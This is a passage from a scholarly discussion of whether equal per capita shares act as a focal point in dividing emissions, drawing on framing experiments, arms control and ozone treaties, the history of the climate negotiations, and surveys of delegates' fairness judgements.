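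Evers, O'Donnell and Inbar (2022), in *Arbitrary Fairness in Reward and Punishments*, found that the unit in which a fine was stated could reverse people's judgement of who had been wronged. In one study, participants read about two companies that had evaded taxes. Some read that the government had fined company A €75,000 and company B €55,000. Others read that it had fined A 50 days' profit and B 55 days' profit. The fines were the same, since A made €1,500 a day and B €1,000, and both groups had been given those figures. On a scale from −50 (extremely unfair to A) to 50 (extremely unfair to B), the average answer was −4.9 when the fines were in euros and 17.4 when they were in days.

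Participants might have assumed that a government has good reasons for setting a fine in days or in euros. Evers and colleagues therefore repeated the test with points, which had no meaning outside the study. Brian earned 50 cents per point and Max earned $1. A supervisor gave Brian a bonus of 25 points, or $12.50, and Max 15 points, or $15. On average, participants who read the bonuses in points thought they were unfair to Max, and those who read them in dollars thought they were unfair to Brian. In a further study with 813 people, some participants also saw the bonuses converted into the other unit. This weakened the effect but did not remove it, so poor arithmetic can explain only part of it.

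Exley and Kessler (2020), in *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed*, found a similar result when people's choices determined others' pay. In their main experiment, participants took money away from two other people, who held small tokens worth 1 cent and large tokens worth 2 cents. In one case, the first person had 140 small and 70 large tokens, and the second had 100 small and 90 large. Each person's tokens were worth $2.80. If the participant had to take 80 small tokens, she could keep the totals equal by taking 40 from each person. She could also take 60 from the first and 20 from the second, which left both with 80 small tokens but made the first person 40 cents poorer than the second.

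When the same participant had to take away large tokens, she could equalise those by taking 10 from the first person and 30 from the second. This made the second person 40 cents poorer. Someone who always equalised the tokens in front of her would therefore favour a different person each time, though neither had done anything to deserve it. In this experiment, people equalised only the tokens they were allocating in 28 to 48 per cent of decisions, depending on what the other two held, even though this made the overall division less equal. The pattern held in further versions with higher stakes, and in one where people's own pay depended on the choice. More than 3,300 people took part across the series.

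These results make it harder to separate coordination from concern for fairness. One of the tests was whether support for equality falls when equality becomes less conspicuous. Evers's participants had nobody to coordinate with, and Exley and Kessler's did not need anyone's agreement, yet what they thought was fair still depended on which unit was most prominent. So if more delegates favour equal per capita shares after a conference discusses emissions per head, they may be coordinating on the obvious division, or the figures may have changed what they sincerely think is fair.

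The results also raise a problem for the view that everyone is entitled to equal emissions. Emissions, like one colour of token, are only one of the things that affect how well off people are. A person in a cold country may need more fuel to be equally comfortable, and a rich person can more easily pay for a substitute. There may be good reasons to divide the atmosphere separately from everything else, but the fact that a treaty is about emissions is not enough to show that emissions are what should be equal.

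### What treaties have equalised

Outside the climate talks, governments have usually equalised something other than shares per person. What they equalised has depended on the subject of the treaty, and they have sometimes changed the unit from one treaty to the next.

Article IV of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The British Empire had about four times as many people as the United States but got the same limit. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had opened the conference by proposing that the limits take account of existing naval strength, measured by the tonnage of each power's largest ships.

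Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. In the 1930s it demanded the same upper limit as the United States and Britain, and when they refused, it left the naval talks in London in January 1936. It had already given notice that it would end the Washington treaty, which expired on 31 December 1936. The ratio had lasted nearly 15 years, but it gave Japan a permanent grievance that it could present as a claim to equality.

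The first Soviet–American agreement to limit offensive nuclear weapons, signed in 1972, was closer to the equal-percentage rule. It froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, which left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 and the United States with 1,054. The United States had reason to accept this because it was ahead in bombers and in warheads per missile. But the inequality was obvious and hard to defend in public. When Congress approved the agreement, it asked the president to seek a later treaty that would not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union. The SALT II treaty of 1979 set the same ceiling for both, initially 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, but it never entered into force.

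The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, in force from 2011, also used parity. Article II allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The United States had more than twice Russia's population, but neither side thought this entitled the United States to twice as many warheads. Even this simple rule needed a counting convention. The treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

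Two nuclear powers may not have needed a focal point to agree on roughly equal limits, since each could build enough weapons to match the other and had little reason to accept less. But that doesn't explain why governments that knew their forces were different in kind still wanted exactly the same number in the text.

Geostationary orbit is a closer comparison with the atmosphere, because no country made it. A satellite in this orbit stays above the same point on the equator, and satellites that use the same frequencies have to keep some distance apart. Developing countries feared that richer ones would take the best positions before they could launch anything. In 1988 the members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, adopted a plan that reserves capacity for each country in certain frequency bands. The plan is still in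 force as Appendix 30B of the Radio Regulations, which bind the members. Its stated objective is to guarantee all countries "equitable access" to the orbit in those bands.

Under the plan, a country has an orbital position and a set of frequencies for covering its own territory, whether it has ten thousand inhabitants or a billion. This is close to parity, although the beams differ because territories vary. Delegates could justify it on technical grounds, since one satellite can serve a whole country and extra viewers don't use up the signal. In many other bands, the same organisation gives priority to operators that file their plans and coordinate with others first.

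The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the most interesting case for the per capita rule because it combined equal percentage cuts with an equal per capita limit. Article 2 required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of CFCs at its 1986 level, then cut it by 20 per cent and later by 50 per cent. Article 5 gave developing countries an extra ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances, originally CFCs and halons, per person and stayed below that amount.

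This ceiling on per capita use did not give everyone an equal share. An industrialised country that had consumed 1 kilogram of CFCs per person in 1986 could still consume 0.5 kilograms after the full cut, while a developing country that used the grace period could not go above 0.3. After those ten years, the developing country had to make percentage cuts too, from a baseline of its average consumption in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. So population mattered only until there was an established level of use to cut.

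The protocol is still in force, and every UN member has joined it. Later amendments replaced the 50 per cent cut with a phase-out of CFCs, which industrialised countries had to complete by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with narrow exemptions. The per capita clause has therefore lost most of its practical importance. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 again sets percentage cuts from a baseline, this time for HFCs, the gases that replaced many of the earlier chemicals. Developing countries start later and have different baselines, but the amendment does not allot countries equal amounts per person.

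### Persons, states and present users

These treaties are too few, and too different, to show how often each kind of equality wins, and powerful countries heavily influenced all of them. But it is fairly easy to see whom the negotiators regarded as the claimants. Warships and missiles protect states from one another, so states were the natural units to compare. In the satellite plan, each member state wanted to be able to serve its own territory. Under the Montreal Protocol, industrialised countries were giving up something their factories already made and their consumers already bought, so present use was the natural starting point. The negotiators used population for countries whose use was still too low to be a reasonable basis for a limit.

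Past success can also make someone seem to have a claim. Roth and Schoumaker describe a man who has bargained many times over a sum of money and always got 80 per cent, because his opponents were secretly working for the experimenter. You now have to bargain with him, and since you both know his record, demanding more than 20 per cent would be risky. In their experiment, they showed that different expectations could sustain themselves, and that players who expected different amounts got different amounts. A country that has always used 60 per cent of a resource has a similar advantage, even if it got there first by accident.

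Equal per capita shares will therefore seem the obvious division only if the parties already see the resource as belonging to persons, with governments claiming shares on their behalf. Publishing an accurate count of the world's population is not enough, since governments have had such figures throughout the history of arms control and have rarely thought them relevant. If A's delegates see the resource as something that present users are being asked to give up, 480/240/80 will seem as obvious to them as 80/240/480 does to C's delegates. If they see it as belonging to states, they may wonder why a country should get more because it has more inhabitants.

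In Schelling's tax problem, the even split also lost its appeal once people saw the two incomes, but nearly everyone switched to the same alternative. Delegates from A and C have no reason to choose the same division, and each side can accuse the other of abandoning equality.

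## Equal per capita emissions in the climate talks

If equal per capita shares are a focal point for dividing emissions, negotiators should keep returning to them, including some whose countries would lose, and should eventually settle on them or something close. The climate talks, which began in 1991, are the longest real test of this prediction, and only the first half has come true. The proposal has come back in every decade, sometimes with support from high emitters, but governments have never adopted it. At Kyoto in 1997 they negotiated percentage targets for the industrialised countries one by one, and since Copenhagen in 2009 most governments have announced their own targets.

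The proposal's persistence proves little by itself, because people who believe in equal rights and governments that stand to gain would keep proposing it anyway. The cases where governments chose something else are more informative, because the records sometimes show what they objected to.

### An argument about sinks

In 1990 the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation in Washington, ranked countries by their contribution to global warming and put Brazil, China and India in the top five. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi objected to how WRI had accounted for the oceans and forests, which reabsorb part of what people emit. WRI had credited this absorption to countries in proportion to their emissions, so the biggest emitters got the biggest credit.

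Countries A, B and C from the earlier example emit 600, 300 and 100 units and have 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the people. If nature absorbs 500 of the 1,000 units, WRI's method leaves A responsible for 300 units, B for 150 and C for 50. If every person has an equal claim on the absorption, A gets credit for only 50 units and is responsible for 550, while C gets credit for 300 and could triple its emissions without exceeding it. Agarwal and Narain used the same measurements as WRI but divided the absorption in proportion to population. WRI had in effect applied the equal-percentage rule, perhaps without noticing that the rule assigned ownership of the absorption.

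Narain recalled in the Centre for Science and Environment's *Equity* that sharing the atmosphere equally "did not provoke much anxiety" in 1992, because few countries were competing for it. That year governments adopted the UN climate convention. They promised to act "on the basis of equity" but did not allocate emissions among countries. The industrialised countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning to their 1990 emissions by 2000.

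### Contraction and Convergence

Immediate equality would have required enormous cuts from rich countries. Contraction and Convergence, a plan by the campaigner Aubrey Meyer and his Global Commons Institute in London, spreads the change over several decades. As the Global Commons Institute's *Contraction & convergence* (2007) explains, governments first choose a safe concentration of greenhouse gases and work out the total that the world can still emit. They then share out each year's emissions. In the simplest version,

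country's share = (1 − w) × its share of emissions at the start + w × its share of population,

where w rises steadily from 0 in the first year to 1 at an agreed convergence date. If A, B and C cut their total from 1,000 units to 400 over 40 years and converge at the end, they get these allowances:

| Year | Total | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| 20 | 700 | 245 | 210 | 245 |
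| 40 | 400 | 40 | 120 | 240 |

The plan moves from the division that suits A to the one that suits C, both of which are conspicuous. But negotiators still have to choose the convergence date, and no date stands out as those divisions do. If the shares converged after 20 years instead of 40, A's allowance over the whole period would fall from 10,800 units to 7,300. A very distant date would make the plan almost the same as the equal-percentage rule.

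Promoters of equal per capita emissions sometimes presented the plan as a practical solution and left out justice. EcoEquity's *The Pew Climate Equity Conference*, a report by two American supporters of per capita rights on a 2001 meeting in Washington, records that Alex Evans of the Global Commons Institute told the audience several times that he was not making a normative argument. Nancy Kete of WRI then attacked equal rights directly, arguing that fairness is subjective and that the talk of rights was mainly about redistributing wealth. She proposed targets for emissions per unit of economic output instead. EcoEquity thought Evans had no good reply because he had omitted the moral case. The plan did have a supporter in the government of a rich country, Denmark's environment minister Svend Auken, who told the meeting that emissions per head, "or at least emission-rights, will have to converge".

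### The last night at Kyoto

During the Kyoto Protocol negotiations on 11 December 1997, India said that emissions trading should rest on equitably allocated entitlements, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997). Trading lets a country that stays below its emissions limit sell the difference, which makes the limit a valuable asset. If limits were based on past emissions, the heaviest emitters would receive the most valuable ones.

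India asked for rules on the "equitable allocation of initial entitlements", and seven countries supported it. One of them, Saudi Arabia, had emissions per head far above the world average and may have been more interested in delay. Zimbabwe wanted to refer to a global ceiling based on contraction and convergence. The United States strongly objected that India's proposal would make trading unworkable, but accepted that both proposals had elements the parties might take up in future. China called equitable rules a matter of human rights.

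The chairman, Raúl Estrada Oyuela of Argentina, warned the delegates that they might be about to "blow up" the whole agreement, and suspended the meeting. When they came back, he had moved trading into a separate article that left the rules to be decided later. The article mentioned verification, reporting and accountability, but not entitlements, and the delegates accepted it.

By then the industrialised countries had nearly finished bargaining over their own targets, which they measured against 1990 emissions. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 per cent, the United States 7 and Japan 6. Russia could stay at its 1990 level, Australia could increase its emissions by 8 per cent and Iceland by 10. Toman and Burtraw estimated that under equal per capita shares, a global cut of 20 per cent would have required the United States to cut its emissions by more than 80 per cent.

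A strict equal-percentage rule failed as well. The EU had proposed a 15 per cent cut for developed countries, and Norway's delegation argued that a flat rate was unfair and made an ambitious agreement impossible. Claussen and McNeilly (1998), in *Equity & Global Climate Change*, point out that the targets came from negotiation and not from explicit criteria. Near the end, Tuvalu's delegate noticed that the draft gave an overall cut of 6 per cent, although the national targets added up to only 5.2. The drafters lowered the overall figure and left the targets alone, so the total was the sum of the national targets rather than an amount divided among countries.

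Population came up earlier in the conference as a reason for exempting countries from limits. When New Zealand proposed that developing countries accept binding limits later, Tanzania's delegate, speaking for the developing countries' group, cited their low emissions per head and ended with "no". The final text set no limits for developing countries.

### From annual shares to budgets

Manmohan Singh, then India's prime minister, promised in June 2007 that India's emissions per head would never exceed those of the industrialised countries. At the end of August, on a visit to Japan, the German chancellor Angela Merkel suggested basing the next climate treaty on emissions per head, which would rise in developing countries and fall in industrialised ones until the two were equal. Germans emitted more than twice the world average per head, so Germany would have lost under this rule.

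The per capita rule probably came closest to being a focal point among heads of government when two leaders with opposed interests chose the same measure within three months. But their offers differed. Singh proposed a ceiling that would not restrict India's emissions for decades, because Indians emitted roughly a tenth as much as people in rich countries. He did not promise to keep India's emissions within an equal share of any fixed total. In December, governments meeting in Bali agreed to negotiate a new deal but did not name a rule for sharing emissions.

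Researchers in China and India, some of them at government institutes, were meanwhile developing a stricter kind of equality. They objected that if only annual emissions converge, the countries that industrialised first keep what they gained on the way. In the example, each person in A would get over seven times as much as each person in C during the 40 years of convergence. The researchers wanted to equalise cumulative emissions per head:

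country's remaining budget = (past emissions of all countries + what the world can still emit) × its share of population − its own past emissions.

Suppose the three countries have already emitted 22,000 units, in the same proportions as today, and can emit 28,000 more. A is entitled to a tenth of the 50,000-unit total, or 5,000 units, but has already used 13,200. It would have to stop emitting at once and would still owe the others 8,200 units. Under Contraction and Convergence, by contrast, it could emit another 10,800.

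The result depends on the year from which emissions are counted. Grasso and Roberts (2013), in *A Fair Compromise to Break the Climate Impasse*, report that some large developing countries wanted to count from 1850 but that developed countries never accepted this. Grasso and Roberts suggested 1990, when scientists understood the problem and governments were already negotiating about it. They started from equal per capita shares, partly because these were popular with policymakers and activists in the South, and adjusted them for each country's income and emissions since 1990. China and India would each have received about 30 per cent of the major economies' budget to 2050, and the EU about 10 per cent.

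Supporters of per capita equality therefore had at least two versions to choose from, annual and cumulative. The cumulative version arguably treats people more equally over time, but it would require far more of the countries that were already refusing the annual one.

### Copenhagen and Paris

At Copenhagen in December 2009, some drafts contained two goals for 2050, halving the world's emissions and cutting those of developed countries by 80 per cent. If the world emits 100 units today and developed countries account for half, these goals would leave developed countries with 10 units and the rest of the world with 40. With 1.2 billion people in developed countries and 7.8 billion elsewhere, the average person in a developed country could still emit about 60 per cent more than the average person elsewhere. China's negotiators insisted on removing both figures, even the one that applied only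 to developed countries.

The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa then worked out a short accord under which industrialised countries would choose their own targets and developing countries would list their own actions. China and India promised to reduce their emissions per unit of economic output. The full conference only "took note" of the accord, but governments kept using its method. A year later, in Cancún, governments agreed that a long-term goal should rest on "equitable access to sustainable development", a phrase that does not specify anyone's share.

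Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government decides its own contribution and submits a new one every five years. The parties agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Either goal implies a limited carbon budget, but the agreement does not divide that budget among countries. Governments were asked to explain why they considered their contributions fair, and many developing countries cited their low emissions per head. Each government could choose a standard of fairness after choosing its target.

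### Why governments did not settle on equal shares

The simplest explanation is that equal per capita shares were outside what the parties would agree to. Evans recounts in *C&C and the Byrd Hagel Resolution* that before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any protocol that limited developed countries' emissions without also setting new commitments for developing ones. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. Contraction and Convergence would have met the first condition, since it gives every country a limit, but a rapid move to equal shares could hardly have met the second. According to the India Environment Portal's *High anxiety*, the leader of a congressional delegation visiting Kyoto told reporters that "meaningful participation" by developing countries meant a treaty that was "fair to the United States".

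If this explanation is right, the failure is only weak evidence against the theory of focal points, which does not predict that equality will sway a country that would do better without a deal. But the explanation is incomplete. With a late enough convergence date, Contraction and Convergence would have cost the United States little more at first than the equal-percentage rule. India's amendment at Kyoto was even vaguer and did not mention equal shares. American negotiators may have feared that if they conceded the principle, they would have no obvious point at which to refuse further concessions when the parties negotiated the date.

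Other ideas of equality also competed with the per capita rule. *The global community and distributions of rights and responsibilities* (Arler, 2020) describes how, before Kyoto, Canada wanted credit for its forests, a Norwegian proposal allowed cold countries more emissions for heating, and American negotiators argued that countries with low emissions per head had let their populations grow. All three countries used impartial language for criteria that suited them. Brazil proposed dividing the burden according to each country's contribution to the rise in temperature.

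Equal shares are harder to define in climate talks than in a laboratory, where two people can each get £5. Delegates who accepted equal shares per person would still have had to decide which year's population to count and, as Arler notes, whether emissions from making exported goods belong to the producer or the consumer. They would also have had to decide whether to count the fuel for international transport, which would increase Denmark's energy consumption by more than half.

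Governments on both sides also preferred not to divide a total. High emitters didn't want a small share, and most developing countries didn't want any limit, even though many would have had allowances to sell. At Kyoto, several countries that supported India's amendment also helped defeat an article on voluntary limits for developing countries. Uganda's delegate warned that such commitments would not stay voluntary. A government that expects its economy to grow quickly may reasonably doubt that a generous allowance will still be generous in 30 years, or that richer countries will honour it.

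The range of agreement probably explains most of what happened at Kyoto, while the reluctance to divide a total better explains Paris, where no government had to accept or refuse a share. Failure also made the rule less credible over time. Eileen Claussen, a former American climate negotiator, and Lisa McNeilly warned in 1998 that agreement would become less likely if enough people thought equal per capita emissions impractical, whether or not they thought them fair. After the 2011 conference in Durban, Narain, one of the rule's best-known advocates, wrote that even climate negotiators "do not really believe" that such sharing can happen, so by her account the rule lacked the shared expectation that a focal point needs.

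Governments have converged on other things, such as 1990 as a base year and, more recently, net zero emissions. As with poison gas, zero has the advantage that countries don't have to divide it among themselves. But a net zero target doesn't settle how much each country may emit before reaching it. The EU has promised net zero by 2050, China by 2060 and India by 2070.

### One price instead of many quotas

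Some economists think that negotiators should agree on a common price for carbon instead of trying to divide up emissions. Martin Weitzman made this argument in 2014, and Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft have developed a similar one. Every country would charge at least the agreed price for each tonne of carbon dioxide, through a tax or by selling permits, and would keep the money. Weitzman thought that a single price was a more natural focal point than a long list of national quotas, since negotiators would have to agree on only one number, which would apply to everyone.

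A common price also changes what each country wants. Suppose ten identical countries each suffer $5 of damage from every tonne that any of them emits. A country acting alone will spend up to $5 to avoid a tonne. If it can vote on a price that binds all ten, it will favour $50, because the other nine will then match its cuts. In talks about quotas, it will instead ask for a larger allowance, because if permits sell for $50, an extra tonne is worth $50 to the country and causes it only $5 of damage.

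Real countries are not identical, however, and would disagree about the price. A poor country that depends on coal may regard the same price as a much heavier burden than a rich country does. Governments can also undo a carbon price by cutting other fuel taxes. To win over poorer countries, Cramton and Stoft proposed a fund into which each country would pay

g × price × (its emissions − its population × world average emissions per head),

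with countries below the average receiving money instead. If g is 0, nobody pays. If g is 1, each country pays or receives exactly what it would under equal per capita shares with trading. If A emitted 480 of 800 units, it would be 400 above its equal share and would pay the price of 400 units multiplied by g. The old dispute thus returns as a dispute over g, though one extra number may well be easier to negotiate than nearly 200 quotas. No worldwide agreement on a common carbon price has tested this.

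Thomas Schelling came to doubt that governments would ever divide emission rights. In *The Cost of Combating Global Warming* (1997), he found it hard to imagine national representatives sharing out permanent rights worth perhaps a trillion dollars. In *What Makes Greenhouse Sense?* (2002), he argued that governments should commit to policies they could carry out, because nobody could punish a large country for missing an emissions target.

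Schelling's preferred precedent was the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War, on which he had worked. The European governments had to divide the aid among themselves. They presented their plans, questioned one another about them, and then accepted a division proposed by two respected officials, without finding a formula. The officials played much the same role as the mediator in his puzzle about the lost $16. In Schelling's view, negotiators could share a large burden without any principle of equal shares, provided they trusted the process and someone suggested the numbers. However, the Marshall Plan governments were dividing a gift rather than a burden, and the United States, which paid for it, was pressing them to agree.

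### Where per capita figures have counted

Emissions per head have had more influence on how governments classify countries and set their own targets. In the 1992 convention, governments noted that emissions per head in developing countries were "still relatively low". They repeated this in the Berlin Mandate of 1995, which exempted those countries from new commitments at Kyoto. EU governments used a partial per capita rule when they divided their joint Kyoto target. Dutch researchers had given them a method that assumed, among other things, that emissions per head from homes and transport would become more equal. After further bargaining, Luxembourg agreed to cut its emissions by 28 per cent, while Portugal was allowed an increase of 27 per cent.

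Britain went further. In 2000 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which advised the government, recommended Contraction and Convergence and calculated that Britain would need to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 60 per cent by 2050. The government adopted that target in 2003. In 2008 the government's new advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, divided a safe level of global emissions in 2050 by the expected population and got between 2.1 and 2.6 tonnes per person. The committee found it hard to imagine a global deal that would let rich countries stay far above that average, and recommended a cut of 80 per cent, which became law the same year. It was relying on what other countries would probably accept, as the coordination explanation would predict, although Britain was choosing its own target and did not need anyone else to agree.

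Countries still set their own emissions pledges. The EU has promised to cut its emissions by between 66.25 and 72.5 per cent from their 1990 level by 2035, and China by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that each country's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition. The standard for each country depends partly on its past emissions and level of development, but the court gave no formula for calculating it. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

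In *Justice in climate cooperation* (2025), Nitin Desai, an Indian economist who helped organise the 1992 Rio summit for the United Nations, proposes a new use for per capita figures. He divides the carbon dioxide the world could emit between 2020 and 2050 by its population in each of those years, and gets 3.3 tonnes per person a year for the 2°C goal and 1.1 tonnes for 1.5°C. He suggests that every country should aim to average 3 tonnes per person a year until it reaches net zero, and that the same figure should separate the countries that must act fastest from the rest. The old list of industrialised countries no longer separates them well, because 20 countries outside it now have high incomes. In The India Forum's *Case Remains for 'Common but Differentiated Responsibility' in Climate Mitigation* (2025), he explains that he leaves out past emissions because the industrialised countries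 will not accept responsibility for them.

His rule would allow countries different total emissions per person because they have chosen different dates for net zero. Counting from 2025, an average of 3 tonnes a year would give the EU 75 tonnes per person by 2050 and India 135 by 2070.

Desai's figures also show how the interests behind the proposal have changed. In 1995 the average person in China emitted 0.7 times the world average, and two years later Chinese delegates at Kyoto described equitable rules as a matter of human rights. By 2023 China's average had risen to 8.4 tonnes per person, 1.8 times the world average. Equal annual shares would now require China to cut its emissions by about 44 per cent even if total world emissions stayed the same.

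## What negotiators, voters and experimental subjects choose

The principle that Chinese delegates defended at Kyoto would now cost China a great deal. If governments call whatever suits them fair, we should be able to predict which kind of equality each will favour from what each kind would cost it. Speeches are a poor test of this, because a delegate who has chosen a principle for financial reasons has no reason to admit it. Several economists have instead surveyed people who attend the talks, and others have studied students and voters.

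### Costs and expected positions

Lange and colleagues first estimated what four rules would cost each of four blocs in 2020. They used an energy model called POLES to get the cost of cutting emissions, and combined this with projections of population, income and emissions. They assumed that the world would emit 15 per cent less than it otherwise would, and that countries could trade allowances at $80 per tonne of carbon (about $22 per tonne of carbon dioxide).

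On these figures, the United States would have 4.5 per cent of the world's people in 2020, so equal per capita shares would give it allowances for 373 million tonnes of carbon. After making all the cuts that cost less than $80 a tonne, it would still emit 1,765 million tonnes. It would have to spend $111 billion on allowances to cover the difference and another $10 billion on its own cuts, a total of 0.69 per cent of its national income. Developing countries would sell allowances worth $227 billion.

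For their 2004 survey, Lange and colleagues emailed about 1,500 people whose addresses appeared in UN climate documents, and 230 took part. Of those who gave a nationality, 46 per cent came from developing countries and 36 per cent from the EU. Only about ten were American and two Russian. Fewer than one in five respondents had negotiated at a UN climate conference. The respondents said how strongly they expected each bloc to support each rule over at most the next 20 years.

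The table gives the cost of each rule as a percentage of the bloc's income. The figure in brackets is the share of respondents who expected the bloc to support the rule to a high or very high degree.

| Bloc | Equal per capita shares | Equal-percentage rule | Polluter pays | Ability to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | 0.334 (40%) | 0.064 (51%) | 0.044 (78%) | 0.056 (56%) |
| Developing countries, including China | −0.423 (60%) | 0.042 (29%) | 0.055 (61%) | 0.056 (66%) |
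| Russia | 0.749 (31%) | 0.047 (54%) | 0.081 (43%) | 0.056 (53%) |
| United States | 0.687 (36%) | 0.072 (61%) | 0.062 (41%) | 0.056 (30%) |

Respondents expected the EU and Russia to favour the rules in exact order of cost, cheapest first. Their expectations for the United States matched its costs poorly, since they thought it would like the ability-to-pay rule least, although that was its cheapest. But that rule was cheap for the United States only if developing economies grew as fast as projected, and its three cheapest rules differed so little in cost that it had little reason to prefer one of them to another.

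The developing countries are the exception. They would have gained money from equal per capita shares and lost money under every other rule, yet respondents ranked equal per capita shares third among the rules these countries would support. Lange and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have been thinking of past emissions when they considered the polluter-pays rule. Counting emissions since 1860 would have lowered that rule's cost to developing countries from 0.055 to 0.030 per cent of income, but they would still have done better under equal per capita shares.

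A statistical analysis that allowed for respondents' backgrounds gave a similar result. The more a rule would cost the EU, Russia or the United States, the less respondents expected that bloc to support it, but the link was not statistically significant for developing countries. Lange and colleagues see this as strong evidence that countries use fairness arguments out of self-interest. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because equal per capita shares would cost each rich bloc far more than the other three rules, which cost about the same. The analysis therefore shows mainly that people expected rich countries to dislike equal per capita shares.

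It also measures expectations about governments' positions, some of which were strange. Almost half of the respondents from developing countries thought the United States would strongly support a rule that would cost it more than nine times as much as any of the other rules. Some of this may have been wishful thinking, since people were more likely to expect the EU, Russia and the developing countries to support a rule that matched their own idea of fairness. That is a problem for coordination, because several delegates could each believe that a different division was the one everybody had in mind.

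### Motives on one's own side and on the other

The same respondents said which reasons played an important part in each bloc's choice of its most important rule.

| Reason | EU | Developing countries | Russia | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Material self-interest | 63% | 86% | 89% | 94% |
| The public's concern for fairness | 88% | 59% | 41% | 44% |
| Making the negotiations easier | 83% | 47% | 49% | 31% |
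| Pressure from industry | 53% | 45% | 70% | 84% |
| Pressure from environmental groups | 79% | 31% | 30% | 47% |

The EU had the best reputation for fairness, even though its expected positions followed its costs perfectly. An earlier version of the study, *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2007), suggested one way to earn such a reputation cheaply. Respondents saw the EU as a strong supporter of exempting poor countries from cuts until their incomes rose. The exemption would have cost the United States and Russia much more than it would have cost the EU.

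Respondents were also less likely to attribute their own side's choice to self-interest. Among EU respondents, 52 per cent thought self-interest was important in the EU's choice, compared with 71 per cent of respondents from developing countries. For the developing countries' choice, the figures were 97 per cent of EU respondents and 75 per cent of respondents from developing countries. The difference remained after Lange and colleagues controlled for other characteristics, but it disappeared in an alternative analysis that they considered less reliable.

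### What delegates would choose themselves

Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler (2014), in *Negotiating Weights for Burden Sharing Rules among Heterogeneous Parties*, asked people who had attended the talks about their own preferences. In 2012 they contacted 5,840 people, mostly from the attendance lists of two recent UN conferences, and got usable answers from 329. Each respondent divided 100 points among seven rules and an "other" category. Three of the rules were equal per capita shares, the equal-percentage rule and ability to pay. Two more were versions of polluter pays, one for current emissions and one for emissions since 1990, and the last two were similar but counted the emissions from producing the goods a country consumed.

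Fewer than 3 per cent of respondents gave all their points to one rule, and about 85 per cent spread them over at least four. Kesternich and colleagues see this as a sign that negotiators could agree on a mixture of rules. But negotiators would also have to agree on how to weight the rules, and no set of weights is as conspicuous as a single rule. Delegates from the EU and other rich countries spread their points over fewer rules than other respondents did.

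The support for equal per capita shares came from an unexpected direction.

| Delegates from | Number | Average points for equal per capita shares | Average points for polluter pays since 1990 | Gave equal per capita shares no points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | 70 | 20.3 | 12.5 | 24% |
| Other, mostly industrialised countries | 32 | 17.5 | 10.5 | 22% |
| Brazil, China and South Africa | 34 | 9.2 | 21.2 | 38% |
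| Small island states | 17 | 5.5 | 23.8 | 41% |
| Other developing countries | 141 | 9.5 | 24.7 | 20% |

Europeans gave the rule about twice as many points as delegates from most developing countries did, although Europe would have paid for it and most developing countries would have gained. China's emissions per head had by then passed the world average, which might explain some of the low scores in its group, but it can't explain those from poorer countries. Their delegates may have doubted that rich countries would ever pay for allowances, or may have preferred a rule that took past emissions into account. European delegates risked little by supporting the rule, because nobody was about to adopt it.

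Kesternich and colleagues remark that writers often call equal per capita shares a focal point because the rule is simple and pragmatic. These delegates gave it an average of 12.7 points, almost exactly what each of the eight categories would have received if everyone had divided their points evenly. This suggests that delegates are unlikely to converge on the rule out of conviction. The survey doesn't directly test whether the rule is a focal point, because delegates reported what they preferred and not what they expected others to choose. The list of options may also have affected the result, since it included four ways of charging countries for their emissions and only one way of dividing by population.

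### Self-serving bias

A delegate who defends the rule that suits her country may be doing so strategically, or she may sincerely think it is fair. Self-serving bias, the tendency to judge the rule that favours oneself as fair, can affect even people who are trying to be impartial.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed experiments on how this bias affects negotiations. In one, pairs of students read the same file about a lawsuit over a traffic accident, then bargained over a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. They could earn a bonus by guessing what a judge had awarded, but plaintiffs still guessed higher amounts than defendants. When students learned their roles before reading the file, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned them afterwards. Students who knew their role while reading seem to have given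 more weight to the evidence that helped them. Asking students to list the weaknesses of their own case made agreement more likely.

People can be selective in the same way when they choose a principle. *Behind the veil of ignorance* (Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment by van Avermaet in which people filled out questionnaires and then divided the pay with someone else. Those who had worked twice as long and finished twice as many questionnaires as the other person kept two-thirds on average, in proportion to the work. Those who had done half as much kept half, as if equality were the right standard. When one person had worked longer and the other had finished more, people in either position tended to keep more than half.

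Kriss and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with climate change. They showed graphs of present and future income per head in two countries to 332 American students in Pittsburgh and 292 Chinese students in Beijing. The students moved a slider to divide the cost of solving a shared problem. This cost was 1 per cent of the countries' combined income. Some read that the countries were the United States and China and that the problem was climate change. Others saw the same graphs but read about "Country A" and "Country B", which had to build a dam, or about two farmers who had to divert a stream.

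| Version | Fair share for China, B or the second farmer, according to Americans | According to Chinese students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States and China | 41.7% | 26.3% |
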